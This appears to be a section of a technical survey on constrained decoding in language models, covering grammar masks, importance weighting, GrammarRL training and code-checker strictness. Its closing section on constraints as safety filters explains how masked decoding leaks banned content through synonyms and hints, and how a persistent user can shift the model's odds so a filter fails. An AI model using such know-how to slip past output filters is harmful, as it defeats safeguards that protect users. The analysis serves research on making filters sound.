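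Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating the effect of the weights in *GrammarRL*. For each input, they drew ten masked outputs from Llama 3.2 1B and scored each by how well the model could reconstruct the input from it. One method returned the output with the best score. The other multiplied each score by the allowed-mass weight, added the results for identical outputs and returned the output with the highest total. On a scale from 0 to 100, the weights raised accuracy from 48.8 to 51.1 for extracting names from sentences and from 43.0 to 44.2 for classifying research abstracts. They lowered it from 34.6 to 30.2 for translating English into gloss, a written notation for sign language.

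In one of the gloss examples, a small model's probabilities were a poor guide to translation quality. The average log-probability per token was −0.98 for the reference translation and −1.02 for a translation that replaced three content words with the filler symbol X and dropped others. The bad translation scored 11 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference. It is probably shorter, so its total probability may well be higher than the reference's. An exact sampler would then return it more often than the reference.

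### Telling the skew from other harm

Masking can also lower accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the skew. Nguyen and colleagues proved that masking never makes a valid output less likely than it is under free generation. So if masking yields fewer correct answers than free generation, the skew alone can't be the reason. Either the mask rejects some correct outputs, or the sampler runs out of time. The same holds when the sampler always picks the most likely token, because a mask that permits the model's own choices doesn't change them.

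A mask can reject a correct output just because of how the model splits it into tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) studied tokens that span two symbols of a grammar, such as a space followed by a quotation mark. A simple mask permits only tokens that fit within one symbol. The model can still write the same text with smaller tokens, but it gives those tokenizations a low probability and often writes different text instead. In one example, the mask forbade the usual token in a JSON record and the model inserted a tab.

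They measured the effect on 400 school maths problems, with Mistral 7B writing its reasoning and answer as JSON.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No mask | 41.5% |
| Mask without tokens that span symbols | 30.8% |
| Mask with only some of these tokens | 10.0% |
| Mask with all of these tokens | 41.8% |
| Fixed template, with the model filling the gaps | 34.5% |

The full mask, called DOMINO, precomputes which sequences of whole and partial symbols each token can complete. In the third row, permitting more tokens surprisingly made the results worse. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that each version led the model to use a different pattern of spaces and line breaks, which can affect its reasoning. The template has a similar problem because a separate program splits the fixed text into tokens.

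Importance weights can't fix this problem, since they apply only to outputs the mask allows. An exact sampler that used the simple mask as its constraint would restore the model's odds among the unnatural spellings but never produce the natural ones.

Token boundaries can also cause ordinary skew, which a sampler can correct. Tuccio and colleagues show this with the same gloss example that produced the translation full of X symbols. The model's most likely first token was THE, with a probability of 82%. The only permitted glosses beginning with THE were longer words, so the mask forced the model to complete THEREFORE-DESC with tokens to which it had assigned almost no probability. Because the permitted continuations of THE have so little total probability, an exact sampler would rarely start with THE.

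### Rules that reject correct programs

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied masks that are stricter than the language they are meant to enforce. They began with a TypeScript type checker that doesn't support several ordinary features, including imports, user-defined types and calls to functions defined further down. They ran six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on 159 HumanEval problems, ten times each at three temperatures, with a limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds per program. They also ran the weakest and strongest models on 390 MBPP problems.

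Freely generated programs passed the tests more often than masked ones in almost every setting. At temperature 0.1 on HumanEval, masking lowered the share of correct programs for all six models, by between 2.8 and 10 percentage points. The strongest model, Qwen-2.5 32B, fell from 82.3% to 72.3%. Only 1% of its masked programs hit the time limit, so most of the loss must come from checker crashes or from correct programs that the checker rejected. The checker often rejected programs that compiled, including 982 (23%) of the 4,231 that Gemma-2 2B generated freely.

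In one of these programs, the model without the mask would call a function `isPalindrome` and define it below. The checker doesn't support calling a function before its definition, but it permits the token `is` because the built-in function `isNaN` starts the same way. With the mask, the model writes `isNaN` instead, then adds a helper function that it never calls. The resulting program compiles but gives wrong answers.

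An exact sampler couldn't write the rejected call either, but it would start with `is` much less often. It would therefore more often write correct programs that the checker accepts, such as one that tests for palindromes inline. Here the overly strict rule skews the output, so correcting the sampler could recover part of the loss. Biagiola and colleagues didn't test a corrected sampler, but AdapTrack's gains over masking on TypeScript versions of the same benchmarks suggest that it would.

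Biagiola and colleagues instead trained two of the models to write programs that the checker accepts. Training raised Qwen-2.5's accuracy on HumanEval with the mask from 72.3% to 77.6%, while its accuracy without the mask stayed near 82%. For Gemma-2 2B, the gap between the two accuracies nearly closed, but only because accuracy without the mask fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The training problems came from the same benchmarks, so the gains might be smaller on new ones.

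Biagiola and colleagues also ran a cleaner test with TOML, a configuration file format simple enough that a grammar can cover all of it. Three models, including the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next with 80 billion parameters, wrote each of 100 documents ten times. The researchers then removed features from the grammar one at a time. The table shows how often the document exactly matched the reference.

| Rule | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
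|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| No optional spaces at all | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |

The complete grammar helps the smallest model most and the largest not at all, since the largest rarely makes syntax errors. Forbidding one optional space severely hurts the largest model's performance, even though every document's data can be expressed without it. The masks differ only in the features they remove, so the drop confirms that seemingly cosmetic details of a grammar can matter as much in 2026 as they did in 2024.

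With that space forbidden, 97% of the largest model's attempts ran out of tokens or time. If the constraint included the token limit, an exact sampler would by definition avoid running out of tokens. But most of the attempts hit the 60-second limit, so an exact sampler might help only if the checks were also faster. A developer who controls the grammar could more easily permit the space.

### Training the model under the mask

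Another way to get better masked outputs is to change the model and leave the sampler alone. This is the purpose of GrammarRL, the training method that Tuccio and colleagues propose. It needs example inputs but no correct answers. For each input, it follows these steps:

1. Generate four valid outputs. Three are masked samples, and the fourth comes from beam search.
2. Score each output with a frozen copy of the original model, without the mask. One score is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input. The other is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the output, which is higher if the output preserves more information.
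3. Divide each score by its typical spread and average the two. Compare the result with the mean for the other three outputs.
4. Adjust the model to make the better outputs more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original.

After training, the model generates one output by greedy decoding under an ordinary mask, which means it always takes the most likely permitted token. The table shows scores out of 100 for the smallest and largest of the three Llama models tested.

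| Task | Model | Original, greedy | Original, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to gloss | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| English to gloss | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Classifying abstracts | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Classifying abstracts | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Extracting names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Extracting names | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

The average gain over greedy masking, across all three tasks and model sizes, is 9.8 points. On gloss, the trained 1B model scores 55.4 on a smaller set of tests, while ten-particle sequential Monte Carlo with a hand-written faithfulness check scores 23.6, lower than greedy masking's 33.9. But the check changes the target distribution, so the comparison doesn't show how well an exact sampler from the model's own distribution would do.

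Training with only the output's log-probability as the reward gives some evidence about when a model's own probabilities are a good guide. The 1B model's score for classifying abstracts falls from 38.4 to 28.8, the 3B model's barely changes, and the 8B model's rises from 47.8 to 51.3. This fits the idea that larger models' probabilities are more useful. But the pattern appears on only one of the three tasks, and the training favours the most probable outputs instead of reproducing the whole distribution.

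On name extraction, training on the same reward made the 1B model leave more fields empty. It omitted 23.7% of the entries that should have been filled, up from 8.6% before training. An empty field is always valid and apparently quite probable, but it is useless. The second score fixes most of this problem, which is why the combined reward works better than either score alone in most settings.

GrammarRL is designed to move probability towards outputs that score well, so the relative odds no longer match those of the original model. It also returns the same output every time for a given input, which makes it unsuitable for generating varied test files. Training took 5 to 18 hours on an H100, and a new grammar requires another run. Tuccio and colleagues describe beam search on the untrained model as slightly stronger for extracting names, but with the 8B model it leads GrammarRL by seven points.

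Tuccio and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using the trained model as a proposal for importance sampling or sequential Monte Carlo. If the weights use the original model's probabilities, the target would stay the same, and a better proposal might need fewer samples to approximate it.

### The constraint as a safety filter

When the constraint is a ban on harmful text, the odds among the remaining outputs affect how much harm gets through. As a harmless example, suppose a child asks a family's chatbot about a birthday present, and the chatbot must not give the surprise away. The filter bans the word "bicycle". Treating each word as one token, the four possible replies have these probabilities:

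| Reply | Model alone | Masked decoding | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a secret." | 78% | 78% | 96.3% |
| "Your present is a bicycle." | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| "Your present is a bike." | 1% | 20% | 1.2% |
| "It has pedals and a bell." | 2% | 2% | 2.5% |

Masked decoding starts the sentence "Your present is a" as often as unmasked decoding does, then swaps the last word. Replies give away the present 22% of the time with or without the mask. Conditioning on the ban makes the model less likely to start that sentence, because most ways of finishing it break the ban. Replies then give away the present only 3.7% of the time.

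But conditioning removes only outputs that the filter detects. The hint about pedals is 39 times less likely than "That's a secret" in both the free model and the target. Its probability rises slightly under the target, and masking can't make it rarer either.

This becomes a serious problem if the free model mostly produces banned text. Suppose a persistent child pushes the chatbot until it would name the bicycle 95% of the time, hint at pedals 4% of the time and keep the secret 1% of the time. If the name is banned and the other two outcomes keep their relative odds, the chatbot gives the hint 80% of the time. Restoring the model's own odds is therefore a poor defence against a user who has already changed those odds.

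A filter can also ban too much. Melcer and colleagues mention harmless words that contain profane ones, a common problem for simple text filters. Masking typically produces an odd word or spelling in these cases, which a reader can notice. Sampling from the target distribution instead makes the model less likely to start any sentence that would need the harmless word. The text then reads naturally, so readers may not notice that the filter has suppressed a legitimate topic.

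*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) reduces this risk by banning whole words instead of the tokens they contain. Its word list produces 871 tokens that might be part of a banned word, but some are harmful only in combination with others, so the constraint checks for complete banned words at every position.

### Tests on banned and toxic text

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested word bans with the game of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. The tests used 194 Italian cards and two open-weight models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b. One method masked every token that matched the beginning of a banned word or its stem. Another let the model finish each word. If the word shared a stem with a banned one, the method deleted it and tried again from its first token. The table shows how often the descriptions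 followed the rules.

| Model | Instructions only | Token mask | Deleting banned words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

Nearly all the remaining failures under the two bans were descriptions that contained the word to be guessed. That word wasn't on the banned list, and the instructions named it but didn't tell the model to avoid it. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b broke the rules more often under the bans than with instructions alone. This may be because the model used the answer itself once its usual related words were unavailable.

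Candussio and colleagues also asked the models to guess the words from the descriptions. When Gemma both wrote and guessed, the right word was among its ten most likely guesses 17.0% of the time after deletion and 11.3% with instructions alone. So the ban didn't make the descriptions less informative by this measure, although descriptions that leaked the answer could account for part of the difference. Neither ban samples from the target distribution. Deletion goes back only to the start of the banned word, so it can still leave the model partway through a sentence that was leading to that word.

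Tests on toxic text have mostly used a classifier as the filter instead of a list of words. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, ordinary sampling had a toxicity rate of 37.25%. Drawing several outputs and choosing the best lowered the rate to 2.75%, and the paper's own method, SConE, lowered it to 0.25%. SConE also raised the rate to 93.75% when the aim was to produce toxic text, so better conditioning can serve harmful aims as well as safe ones. The results don't include a token mask.

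*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) used one classifier to guide the text and also had a separate service, Perspective API, rate its toxicity. The separate rating matters because the target guarantees only that the text passes the guiding classifier. The method produced less toxic text than the alternatives tested, with similar fluency, across 1,000 prompts with 20-token continuations.

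No measurement published in 2025 or 2026 seems to compare masked decoding with the target distribution on banned or toxic content. The closest test is still the one on banned letters by Melcer and colleagues, in which AprAD, a less distorted sampler, followed the intent of the rule better than masking did. The bicycle example shows why conditioning could make a filter safer, but how often it does so with real models and filters is unknown.
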